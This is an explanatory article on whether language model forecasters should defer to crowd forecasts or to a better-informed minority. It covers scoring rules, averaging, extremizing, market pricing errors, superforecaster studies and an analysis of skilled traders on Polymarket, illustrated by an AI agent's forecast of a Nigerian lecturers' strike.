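# Should language model forecasters follow the crowd or a better-informed minority?

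## What a language model forecaster does and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting here means estimating the probability of an event happening by a set date, such as a court upholding a law, a central bank cutting its rate, or a union calling a strike. People have long done this in tournaments and on betting markets, and researchers have used the results to identify who is good at it. Superforecasters are people selected for sustained top accuracy in such tournaments.

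A language model forecaster is a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text) that gives probabilities for future events. It usually uses search and combines the results of several runs. The best are now about as accurate as strong human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* and Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

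A language model forecaster gets almost all its information from other people, and those people disagree. Often there is a crowd consensus, which combines many people's forecasts into an average, a median or a market price. Sometimes there is also an informed minority, a few people whose evidence or skill makes their forecasts more accurate than the crowd's. What the model should do when the two disagree depends partly on how it produces its forecast and on what the scoring rewards.

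### One question from start to finish

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, asked AI agents 1,417 forecasting questions. One was whether the union of Nigerian university lecturers, which was in dispute with the government in October 2025, would declare a new nationwide strike lasting at least seven days between 15 October and the end of the year. The agents are language models that can call tools such as a search engine, read the results and choose the next call. Because the events were already over when the test took place, the agents searched a frozen store of about 10,000 web pages for each question instead of the live internet.

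The agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 began with three broad searches and opened reports from Nigerian news sites, which described a two-week warning strike already in progress. The agent concluded in a note that the answer was yes because the strike had reached its seventh day. In a later note, it corrected itself. The warning strike had begun on 13 October, two days too early to count, so the answer depended on whether the union would call another one. Further searches found a threat from the union's president, Chris Piwuna, that if the lecturers walked out again, the stoppage would be total, with "no going back". The agent also found reports that many branches had voted to carry on, and news of progress on five of the union's seven demands. It answered 72%. A second run, from scratch, gave 75%.

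A typical agent in the study made 10 to 20 tool calls in five or six minutes and read 5 to 20 pages in full. The Opus agent cost 55 cents a question.

Many systems use more than one run per question. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) has ten agents research the same question independently. A supervisor, itself a language model, checks their reasoning for disagreements, such as over the base rate (how often events of this kind happen), and runs its own searches to settle them. If the supervisor reports high confidence in its revised forecast, the system uses that forecast. Otherwise, it uses the plain average of the ten. An older design, in which a model read all the forecasts and tried to write a better one, did worse than the plain average. Alur and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to give outlying opinions too much weight.

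The last step is recalibration. Language models hedge: where the evidence supports 0.85, they often answer something like 0.6. Platt scaling, the correction that Alur and colleagues use, stretches forecasts away from one half. It converts the probability *p* to log odds, multiplies by a constant and converts back:

log(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *d* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), with *d* = √3 ≈ 1.73.

If a system had averaged the two runs on the Nigerian strike and applied this formula, the average of 73.5% would have become a final probability of about 85%. There was no strike. The union suspended its warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government on 23 December. Stretching would have made this forecast worse, as it does whenever the raw forecasts are on the wrong side of 50%. They are usually on the right side, so stretching usually helps.

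### Where other people's opinions come in

A language model's forecasts are shaped by the opinions in its training text, even before anyone asks it a question. News, books and forum threads contain many predictions and common beliefs, and far more of this writing comes from people with ordinary knowledge of a subject than from the few who know it well. A little of it consists of forecasts in the strict sense. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that puts new questions to both models and people, publishes the human forecasts and the written reasons for them for use in training models.

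Nearly everything the agent learned about the Nigerian dispute from the retrieved pages came from accounts by the union, branch officials and reporters. A search can also return a betting market's current odds, so Alur and colleagues blocked the largest market sites whenever they wanted to test their system without those odds.

Finally, the prompt may contain the shown price, which is the market or community forecast for the question. Karger and colleagues call it the freeze value because they record it on the day they draw up the question set. One of their questions is whether the Cavendish banana's share of world banana exports will fall below half before 2035. The prompt includes the value 0.48 and a note that this is "the community prediction". A model can then repeat that number instead of reasoning about fungus and plantations.

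### How a forecast earns its score

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
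| 0.6 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Raising a forecast from 60% to 90% improves the score by 0.15 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.45 if it does not. On the strike question, which resolved no, the agent forecast 72% and scored 0.52. A stronger system that Liptay and colleagues built forecast 30% and scored 0.09.

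Could a forecaster do better by shading the number up or down? Say the forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*. With probability *q* the score will be (1 − *p*)², and with probability 1 − *q* it will be *p*². The expected score is therefore

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term on the right does not depend on the report. The first is a square, so it reaches its minimum of zero when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.33 from reporting 0.9. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

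Under many natural-looking scoring rules, forecasters can score better on average by reporting a probability they don't believe. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public events, gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual result. For the chance of rolling a six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a false answer of 5% scores 0.80.

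A forecaster whose probabilities are ten percentage points off the true ones on every question adds only 0.01 (0.1 squared) to its expected Brier score, so small differences between scores can reflect real differences in skill. In tests by Alur and colleagues, a single run scored 0.118, the average of ten runs scored 0.114, and recalibrating that average lowered the score to 0.108.

Accuracy depends on calibration and refinement, and a forecaster can easily have one without the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% occur. Liptay and colleagues give the example of a meteorologist who forecasts London's average chance of rain every day and never looks at the radar. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella, because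 they lack refinement, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Their own results include a mild case of this. Of four frontier agents, the one running on xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best calibration but the worst Brier score, 0.165 against 0.131 for the Opus agent.

A proper scoring rule gives a forecast the same score whether the forecaster worked it out or copied it. A forecaster who copies a good crowd forecast therefore gets a good score but contributes nothing. For this reason, Metaculus hides the community forecast during the opening period of many tournament questions. When a language model's prompt includes a market price, a low Brier score alone is weak evidence of forecasting ability, because the model could have copied the price.

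### Where the crowd's number comes from

Prediction markets and forecasting websites produce their numbers in quite different ways, and the difference affects whose opinion counts.

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a dollar if the event happens. Polymarket, one of the large ones, does not set an opening price. The first price appears when two people's offers add up to a dollar, such as 60 cents for a Yes share and 40 cents for a No share, and the market turns that dollar into one share of each kind. From then on, the site displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If those are 34 and 40 cents, it displays 37%, though nobody may have traded at that price or think the chance is 37%. When the gap is wider than ten cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead.

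Why should such a price have anything to do with a probability? Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out conditions under which it does. They assume traders with logarithmic utility, for whom an extra dollar matters less the richer they are. At price π, a trader with wealth *y* who believes the probability is *q* will then want to hold *y*(*q* − π) / (π(1 − π)) shares, where a negative number means selling. Purchases must equal sales, and the only price at which they do is

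π = Σ*yq* / Σ*y*,

the average belief weighted by wealth. If rich and poor traders hold the same spread of beliefs, this is simply the mean belief. Under other attitudes to risk the price drifts from the mean, usually by little, and most near 0 and 1. Traders who are less averse to risk tend to pull prices towards 50 cents, which would leave long shots overpriced. The weighting by wealth may be an advantage if accurate traders grow rich over time.

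Metaculus, which has no traders, calculates its community forecast as a median of its users' probabilities, giving recent forecasts more weight and leaving out bots by default. In the site's own example, three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20% produce a community forecast of 60%. If the lowest forecast were 1% instead, the community forecast would still be 60%, because a median depends on which side of the middle each forecast falls, not how far from the middle it is.

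In the market of Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the same three people would produce a price of 53 cents if they had equal wealth, and 37 cents if the doubter had four times as much money as each of the others. So "the crowd's forecast" could be 60%, 53% or 37% without anyone changing their mind. The example also shows that a market already leans towards a minority if that minority has the money to back its view.

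The probability of an outcome is different from the share of people who expect it. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a market put George W. Bush's chance of re-election at 55%, while polls found that about 62% of people thought he was the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that the two figures are compatible. If everyone had put Bush's chance at 55%, all of them would have named him the likelier winner. Most text records who people think will win but seldom how sure they are, so a language model that treated the share of people expecting a win as the probability of that win would be badly wrong.

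### Popular error and motivated opinion

Metaculus says its community forecast is accurate because individual biases tend to balance out, provided the whole group is not biased in the same way. Two different things can cause the whole group to share a bias.

Popular error is a misconception that many people sincerely share, so they are wrong in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) looks back at a 2022 contest that rewarded 169 superforecasters and subject experts for accurate predictions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Nearly everyone probably underrated the pace of AI in mathematics, although one surprise does not prove this, since events with a 2.3%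 chance happen about once in 43 tries. Nobody had an obvious reason to understate the pace. Averaging does not remove this kind of error, called shared error, because many forecasters have it in common.

Motivated opinion is a view shaped by what its author wants or stands to gain. Piwuna's "no going back" is an example. A union leader in the middle of pay talks has good reason to make a strike sound certain, because the threat is what pushes the other side to make concessions. At the same press conference, Piwuna said that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide when to begin an indefinite one. The agent had that remark in its notes but left it out of its final reasoning. Liptay and colleagues conclude that the agent mistook a bargaining position for a commitment.

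Popular error and motivated opinion call for different precautions. Evidence that the crowd has not taken in helps against popular error. Motivated opinion poses a different problem, because the people who voice it are often very well informed. Few people knew more about the union's intentions than its president, but taking the president's words at face value misled the forecaster. A proper scoring rule gives the forecaster a reason to be honest, but it has no effect on the honesty of the people the forecaster quotes. Anyone who wants a model to give more weight to better-informed people therefore has to consider both what those people know and what they want.

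There are three main views on whom a language model forecaster should follow. The first is that it should follow the crowd, because the combined forecast of many people is more accurate than nearly any one person's. The second is that it should follow a better-informed minority, because most people's opinions add little evidence and may add a shared error. The third is that it should use the outcomes of past questions to learn how much to trust each group.

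## The case for following the crowd

People who favour following the crowd argue that forecasters tend to go wrong in different ways. One may miss the latest news, while another makes too much of it. Averaging their forecasts cancels part of both mistakes, so the average is usually closer to the truth than a forecast picked at random from the group. On this view, a forecaster who disagrees with the crowd should doubt their own reasoning before the crowd's, and a language model should start from the market price or community forecast and seldom move far from it.

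### The arithmetic of averaging

Part of the argument is plain algebra and holds for any group of forecasters. Let *y* be the outcome (1 or 0), *p*ᵢ the forecast of person *i*, and *m* the average forecast. Each person's error splits into two parts:

*p*ᵢ − *y* = (*p*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *y*).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (*p*ᵢ − *m*)² + (*m* − *y*)² + 2(*p*ᵢ − *m*)(*m* − *y*). Now average over everyone. The last term vanishes, because differences from an average always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

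(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*p*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*p*ᵢ − *m*)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error minus the spread of the forecasts.

Suppose three people forecast 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.14. The average forecast is 0.667, and the spread around it is 0.029. By the identity, the average forecast's squared error is 0.14 − 0.029 = 0.111, which matches (0.667 − 1)². If the event does not happen, the individual squared errors average 0.473 and the average forecast's is 0.444, again 0.029 lower.

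Averaging improves on the typical member of the group whenever members disagree, even if they are neither skilled nor independent. But the person who said 0.9 scored 0.01, far better than the average forecast. The identity is a good reason to prefer the average to a forecaster chosen at random, but it gives no reason to prefer the average to one already known to be better.

A more ambitious argument comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group voting on a question with one right answer. Suppose each member has the same chance of being right, above one half and independent of whether the others are right. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the probability of a correct majority then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of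 the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

Independence is a hard condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee it, because people who never meet can still rely on the same evidence. For example, everyone who followed the Nigerian lecturers' dispute through the newspapers read the same threat from the union president.

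One way to repair the theorem is to assume only that votes are independent once the shared evidence is fixed. It then applies only if members are more often right than wrong even when that evidence is misleading, and few people are. Suppose jurors are right 65% of the time when the witnesses are honest but only 30% of the time when a witness lies convincingly, which happens in one trial out of ten. A single juror is right in 61.5% of trials. A huge jury is nearly always right when the witnesses are honest and nearly always wrong otherwise, so it is right about 90% of the time. That is much better than one juror, but adding more jurors won't improve it further. According to the encyclopedia, too, it is plausible that larger groups are more reliable, but not that huge ones are infallible.

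### Why the average can be too cautious

Unlike Condorcet's voters, who say yes or no, forecasters give probabilities, and a plain average of probabilities can lose some of what the group knows. Suppose an event looks like an even bet before anyone investigates. Two people each find a separate piece of evidence that raises the odds to 7 to 3, so both forecast 0.7, and their average is also 0.7. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, getting 49 to 9, or a probability of about 0.84.

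Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the average away from one half:

*p*′ = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

With *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 2, the formula gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, which is the forecast that the person with both pieces of evidence would make. Alur and colleagues use the same formula, written with logarithms, to stretch their system's forecasts.

The right value of *a* depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If both people in the example had read the same report, 0.7 would already be correct and *a* should be 1. Real groups usually share some of their evidence but not all of it, so *a* has to be estimated from earlier questions. Extremizing still follows the crowd because it uses only the crowd's forecasts, although it may produce a number that nobody in the crowd gave.

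### Lewis's argument for modesty

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, uses a thought experiment to argue that someone who has studied a question should give their own conclusion no extra weight. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees. They have shared all their arguments about whether a certain tree is an oak, but Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about the tree and has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 0.6. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so Lewis concludes that they should say 0.6 too. Over thousands of such trees, averaging their estimates would produce smaller errors than siding with either of them.

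Lewis argues that this doesn't throw away what Adam noticed about the leaves, because Adam's 0.8 already includes it. If Adam starts from 0.6 and then moves up because of the leaf shapes, he counts them twice.

Lewis recommends matching one's opinion to an idealised consensus of experts, with more weight on the better judges. Someone with an atomic clock learns almost nothing from also reading a sundial. A forecaster should therefore defer to a market price or a community median only to the extent that the people behind it judge at least as well as the forecaster does. This position is quite close to that of people who would follow an informed minority, but Lewis disagrees with them about how often a person can tell that the usual experts are wrong. Lewis asks people who dismiss a consensus as biased, "How are you better?" In Lewis's experience, even people with a reputation for being right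 against the consensus are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not.

New evidence is a harder case because a forecaster may have seen something the experts have not. Lewis advises predicting what the experts would think once they had seen it, while allowing for the common tendency to overrate one's own discoveries. A language model that finds a court ruling published ten minutes ago could do this by estimating where the market price will settle after traders read the ruling.

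Deference can harm the group's judgment, as Lewis acknowledges. Suppose that Beatrice takes the advice and announces 0.6 instead of 0.4, and that a third person, Charlie, privately thinks 0.4. The three private opinions average 0.53. Averaging Adam's 0.8, Beatrice's announced 0.6 and Charlie's 0.4 gives 0.6, because Adam's opinion is counted one and a half times. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *in defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations of people guessing a cow's weight in turn. The more each person relied on the average so far, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

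Lewis's remedy is for forecasters to share an estimate based on their own reading of the evidence, but act on a separate, all-things-considered estimate. This would also work for language models, as long as whoever combines the forecasts knows which of the two estimates each model has given.

### How crowds have done against professionals and models

Company earnings are one area where a crowd can be compared with paid experts. In September 2025, Polymarket began listing contracts that pay a dollar if a company's quarterly earnings per share exceed Wall Street analysts' average forecast as of the contract's opening. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, studied the 299 contracts from the first two months. Counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction that the company would beat the forecast, the market was right 68% of the time a week before the announcement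 and 77% of the time the day before. Analysts who revised their forecasts after the contract opened moved them in the right direction only 62% of the time.

The market's lead is less impressive than it looks. Companies in the sample beat the forecast 74% of the time, so a person who predicted "beat" for every company would have done better than the market did a week ahead, and only about three percentage points worse than it did on the last day. The comparison with analysts is also rough, because it counts even a tiny upward revision as a prediction that the company will beat the earlier forecast, and it covers 171 announcements, compared with 294 for the last-day prices.

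The prices themselves are better evidence because they distinguish between companies, which predicting "beat" every time cannot do. On the day before the announcement, a price ten cents higher went with a success rate about nine percentage points higher, close to the ten points that perfect calibration would produce.

Motive may partly explain why traders outdo people who study these companies for a living. Analysts want to stay on good terms with company managers, managers like to beat forecasts, and many researchers think that analysts keep their forecasts low to help them do so. A trader who skews a price in the same way loses money. The analysts still knew things that the traders did not: surprises relative to analysts' forecasts explained 3.6% of the variation in how share prices reacted to the announcements, surprises relative to market prices explained 4.0%, and the two together explained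 5.8%. This result favours combining the two groups over replacing one with the other. Gomez-Cram gives an updated last-day figure of 78% in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, but credits the accuracy of prediction markets to a small informed minority of traders.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested whether averaging works for language models too. Twelve models, from GPT-4 to some much weaker ones, answered 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and drew 925 human forecasters. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers took the median of all the answers to each question. These medians had a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for the human median and 0.25 for answering 50% every time. With only 31 questions, the study could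 rule out large differences between the two crowds but not modest ones.

Only three of the twelve models did better than the median of all twelve forecasts, much as the averaging argument would suggest. One of the three was GPT-4, which scored 0.15 by itself, so anyone who had known beforehand which model was best might have done better using it alone. The median also didn't correct a lean towards "yes" that many of the models shared. The models' forecasts averaged 57%, but only 45% of the events happened.

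In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 first made their own forecasts. The researchers then told them the human median and invited them to revise, with a reminder that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong. For comparison, the researchers also took the plain average of each model's first forecast and the human median.

| Brier score | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
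| Model's revision after seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Plain average of first forecast and human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both models forecast more accurately after seeing the crowd's forecast. They sensibly adjusted more when they had started further from it, but simply averaging each model's original forecast with the crowd's was more accurate than the models' own adjustments. The models date from 2023, and current ones forecast much better, so equal weights may no longer be best. The experiment also doesn't support copying the crowd outright, since the average gave half the weight to the model's own forecast.

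### When a small group beats a huge one

A simple model shows how much shared error can hurt forecasts. Suppose the true probability of an event is *q* and each forecaster reports *q* + *b* + *e*ᵢ, where *b* is a bias that everyone shares and *e*ᵢ is a personal error that averages zero and has standard deviation *s*. Suppose also that any two forecasters' personal errors have correlation *r*, perhaps because they read some of the same reports.

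The average of *n* forecasts then misses the true probability by *b* plus the average personal error. To find the variance of that average, add up *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², and divide by *n*². The expected squared error is therefore

*b*² + *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

More forecasters shrink only the part divided by *n*. However large the crowd grows, *b*² + *rs*² remains.

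If everyone in a huge crowd overrates an event by 0.15 and their personal errors are otherwise independent, the crowd's average has an expected squared error of 0.15² = 0.0225. Five forecasters with no shared bias, whose personal errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.2, would beat the crowd, because their average has an expected squared error of 0.04 × (0.2 + 0.8/5) = 0.0144. One such forecaster alone would do worse than the crowd, with an expected squared error of 0.04, but the average of three would do better.

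The result depends on the size of the crowd's bias. If the bias were 0.10, the crowd's expected squared error would be 0.01, lower than that of the five. The two groups would have equal expected squared error at a bias of 0.12. The example also assumes that the crowd's personal errors are independent. If they had the same standard deviation and correlation as those of the five, the crowd's expected squared error would rise by 0.008, and the five would be more accurate even at a bias of 0.10.

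A large crowd is therefore a safe guide when its shared bias is small. But the forecasts alone don't show how large that bias is. A million closely agreeing forecasts would have the same spread whether they were all right or all wrong by the same amount.

### Known errors in market prices

Some shared errors are regular enough to measure. For *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected more than 300,000 contract prices from Kalshi, a federally licensed prediction market in the United States, covering 2021 to April 2025. The prices predicted outcomes well and became more accurate as each market neared its close, but long shots were too expensive. People who bought contracts for less than ten cents lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. This pattern appeared in both thinly and heavily traded markets, though it seems to have been weaker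 in 2025.

For a forecaster, this error is much smaller than the traders' losses suggest. According to the line Bürgi and colleagues fitted to all their prices, an event priced at five cents happens about 3.4% of the time. A trader who buys at that price can expect to lose nearly a third of the stake before fees, but a forecaster who copies the price adds only about 0.0002 to the expected Brier score. The error matters more to someone deciding how much to spend on guarding against a rare disaster, because the forecast overstates the risk by almost half.

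Some election prices have been much harder to defend. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* reports that in late November 2020, weeks after Donald Trump had lost the US presidential election, traders were still paying up to nine cents for contracts on a Trump victory by 280 or more electoral votes. His campaign was not contesting enough states for that to be possible. One betting site had also posted odds that are very hard to reconcile, giving Trump a 53% chance of re-election while making Joe Biden the clear favourite in every swing state.

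*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. By the paper's measure, 93% of the markets on PredictIt, a US exchange with low betting limits, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The exchanges offered different sets of contracts, so some of the gap may reflect harder questions. However, identical contracts also had different prices on different exchanges, which differences in difficulty cannot explain. Opportunities to profit from these price differences were most common in the final two weeks, when interest in the election was greatest.

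Defenders of prediction markets cite the 2024 election, when the markets leaned towards Trump and he won. *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024), from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that the largest trader, whose bets on Trump some people had seen as manipulation, was pushing prices towards the right answer and stood to make almost $50 million. This is a fair reply to the charge of manipulation, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because one election cannot show whether a probability slightly above one half was well judged.

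The US midterm elections of November 2026 provided many more races, and analyses disagree about how accurate the markets were. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that markets did no better than forecasts built on polls and similar data for most of the campaign, but did better near election day, when the polls had become stale. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) likewise reports that markets mostly beat late polls at predicting the winners of several key races. *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) reports that FiftyPlusOne's statistical forecasts were better calibrated than Kalshi and Polymarket, though Morris helps produce the FiftyPlusOne forecasts. Elections in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin earlier in the year had produced big surprises for the markets,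 according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026).

If the Times analysis is right, much of the markets' advantage comes from speed. A price can change within minutes of a news report, while a polling average changes only when a new poll comes out. Deferring to a price would then make the most sense for a language model when news is arriving quickly, and less sense months before the event, when a good statistical forecast may be just as accurate.

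### Are the errors too hard to exploit to matter?

Defenders of market prices often argue that if a price were plainly wrong, somebody would make money by correcting it, and that errors that persist are usually too small or too awkward to exploit. In September 2024, for example, a trader could in principle have guaranteed a gain of about 4% in two months by betting against Trump on Polymarket and against Kamala Harris on PredictIt. *Movements in the prediction markets* (2024) explains why few people could do it. PredictIt accepted only US residents, capped each position at $850 and charged heavy fees, while Polymarket ran on cryptocurrency and took no cash deposits from US residents.

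Rothschild and Pennock had already found such gaps in *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets*. The prices of identical contracts on different exchanges differed, sometimes for months, by enough to earn 1 to 5% after costs. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the overpricing of long shots on Kalshi survives partly because the markets are too small to interest professional investors. Half of the contracts in their data attracted less than about $9,000 in total. The profits are also risky. People whose offers for contracts at 50 cents or more found takers earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%.

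Fees, betting limits and the risk of loss help explain why pricing errors last, which weakens the idea that a price must already reflect everything people know. These obstacles don't stop a forecaster, who only has to write down a better number. Someone who cannot profit from the gap between Polymarket and PredictIt can still average their prices, and can estimate a five-cent long shot's chance at 3.4% without finding anyone to trade with.

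Corrections of this kind work because the crowd errs in the same direction across questions, but many shared errors vary in direction. A crowd may overestimate the chance of one labor strike and underestimate the chance of the next, and a forecaster cannot tell from its past prices which way it is wrong this time. To correct such an error, the forecaster needs to know something about the dispute that the crowd has missed.

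## The case for following a better-informed minority

People who would follow a better-informed minority doubt that most members of a crowd have any evidence of their own. If a thousand people have read the same newspaper report about a lawsuit and five have also read the court filings, the average forecast mostly reflects the newspaper report. On this view, a language model should give most weight to forecasters with strong records, or to traders whose bets move prices towards the truth. The best evidence comes from a tournament that the US intelligence services sponsored and from Polymarket's trading records.

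### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which research teams competed to forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and scored their forecasts as the questions resolved. At the end of each year, it named roughly the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together for the following year.

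In *Superforecasting* (2015), Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, report that the 58 people named superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for the other volunteers. (The project added together the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so these scores would be about 0.125 and 0.185 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.) That gap proves little about skill, because the project chose these people for their low scores, and the best 58 of a few thousand people guessing at random would also score better than the rest.

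The superforecasters' lead grew in the second year, when lucky guessers should have fallen back towards the average. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

Some of the superforecasters' lead came from how they worked. In the project's experiments on ordinary volunteers, about an hour's training in things like base rates improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and working in a team improved it by 23%. The superforecasters had the best teammates available, so their later scores reflect both their own talent and their teammates' help.

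The volunteers had no access to secret reports, so any advantage the superforecasters had came from finding and weighing public information, which a language model with a search engine can also read.

### Small elite crowds against large ordinary ones

Pavel Atanasov, Jens Witkowski, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock tested whether a small group of much better forecasters also beats a large ordinary crowd, whose errors have more chance to cancel. They used the project's data, covering 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions over four years. The economist Robin Hanson, who had competed in the tournament with another team, summarises their study in *Elite-Only Financial Markets*.

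Some participants gave probabilities in polls, and others traded in one of two kinds of market. One matched buyers with sellers, as Polymarket does. The other used Hanson's design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which an automated dealer always quotes a price. Hanson's design was more accurate than the matching market, mainly when there were few traders. It was about as accurate as the best way of combining the polls.

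Who was in the crowd mattered more than whether it used a market or a poll. Crowds made up only of the top 2% of forecasters from an earlier year were about 14% to 18% more accurate than ordinary crowds. If an ordinary crowd had a Brier score of 0.10, an elite one would score about 0.084. Markets and polls were equally good at identifying the elite. The authors concluded that a manager who wants accurate forecasts should use a small crowd with a good record. One of Hanson's readers points out that Mellers and Tetlock founded a company that sells forecasting services, so they have a financial interest in that advice.

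Hanson accepts relying on a better-informed minority when a manager can ask a thousand people 150 questions over four years and trusts a subordinate to choose the winners fairly. For markets that inform law or policy, however, Hanson prefers to let almost anyone trade. Hanson imagines a stock market in which only the top 2% of contestants in a trading contest may speculate. Prices might become more accurate, but contestants could cheat by privately buying winning trades, and insiders could take over the body that certifies the elite. Speculators would also have less money to win, because skilled speculators now earn most of their profits from less skilled ones.

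A company that trains a language model forecaster can score thousands of sources on past questions, as the manager would. But, as with the institution, outsiders may have no way to check whether it chose the "elite" for accuracy or for agreeable opinions. How well anyone can choose experts in advance is a separate, large question.

### Who moves Polymarket's prices

Anyone can trade in an open market, but a few people may still produce most of its accuracy. Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Jensen and Howard Kung examined Polymarket's complete trading record for 2023 to 2025 in *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026). The record covers 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion of trading.

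Their first problem was luck. With so many accounts, some would make a fortune by tossing coins. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes how they dealt with it:

1. Take everything an account traded and add up its actual profit.
2. Keep the events, markets, prices, amounts and times as they were, but choose at random whether the account bought or sold. All its trades on the same event switch direction together, because they usually belong to one bet.
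3. Calculate what the account would have earned, and repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Compare the actual profit with the simulated ones. If fewer than 5% of the simulations do as well, call the account skilled.

Suppose an account bought 100 Yes shares at 40 cents and the event happened, for a profit of $60. If it had sold them at that price instead, it would have lost $60. If an account won the same amount on each of *n* events, a simulation with random directions would match its total profit only if every direction matched the real one, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. That probability is 6.3% for four events and 3.1% for five, so the account needs at least five events to pass the test.

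The accounts fell into these classes:

| Class | Share of accounts | How the researchers defined it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% | Fewer than 5% of simulations did as well |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | Made a profit, but chance could explain it |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | Made a loss, but chance could explain it |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% | More than 95% of simulations did as well or better |
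| Market makers | 0.1% | Identified by their steady offers to both buyers and sellers |

Skilled winners and market makers took just over 30% of all gains, and lucky winners took nearly all the rest. Only 12% of the most profitable accounts counted as skilled, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*, so a list of the biggest winners is a poor guide to who knows most.

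When skilled accounts bought, the price tended to rise in the next period and the event was more likely to happen. Gomez-Cram reports that these accounts react to news the moment it arrives, and credits them with most of the market's price discovery, the process by which new information gets into the price. The majority of accounts produced most of the trading volume without making prices more accurate.

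### How much of the 3% is skill?

The 3.14% figure is weak evidence by itself, because up to one in twenty accounts with no skill would pass a 5% cut-off by chance. It is better evidence that 44% of the accounts classified as skilled on some events passed again when the researchers tested them on others. Nechepurenko compares this with about 10% for skilled managers in studies of mutual funds.

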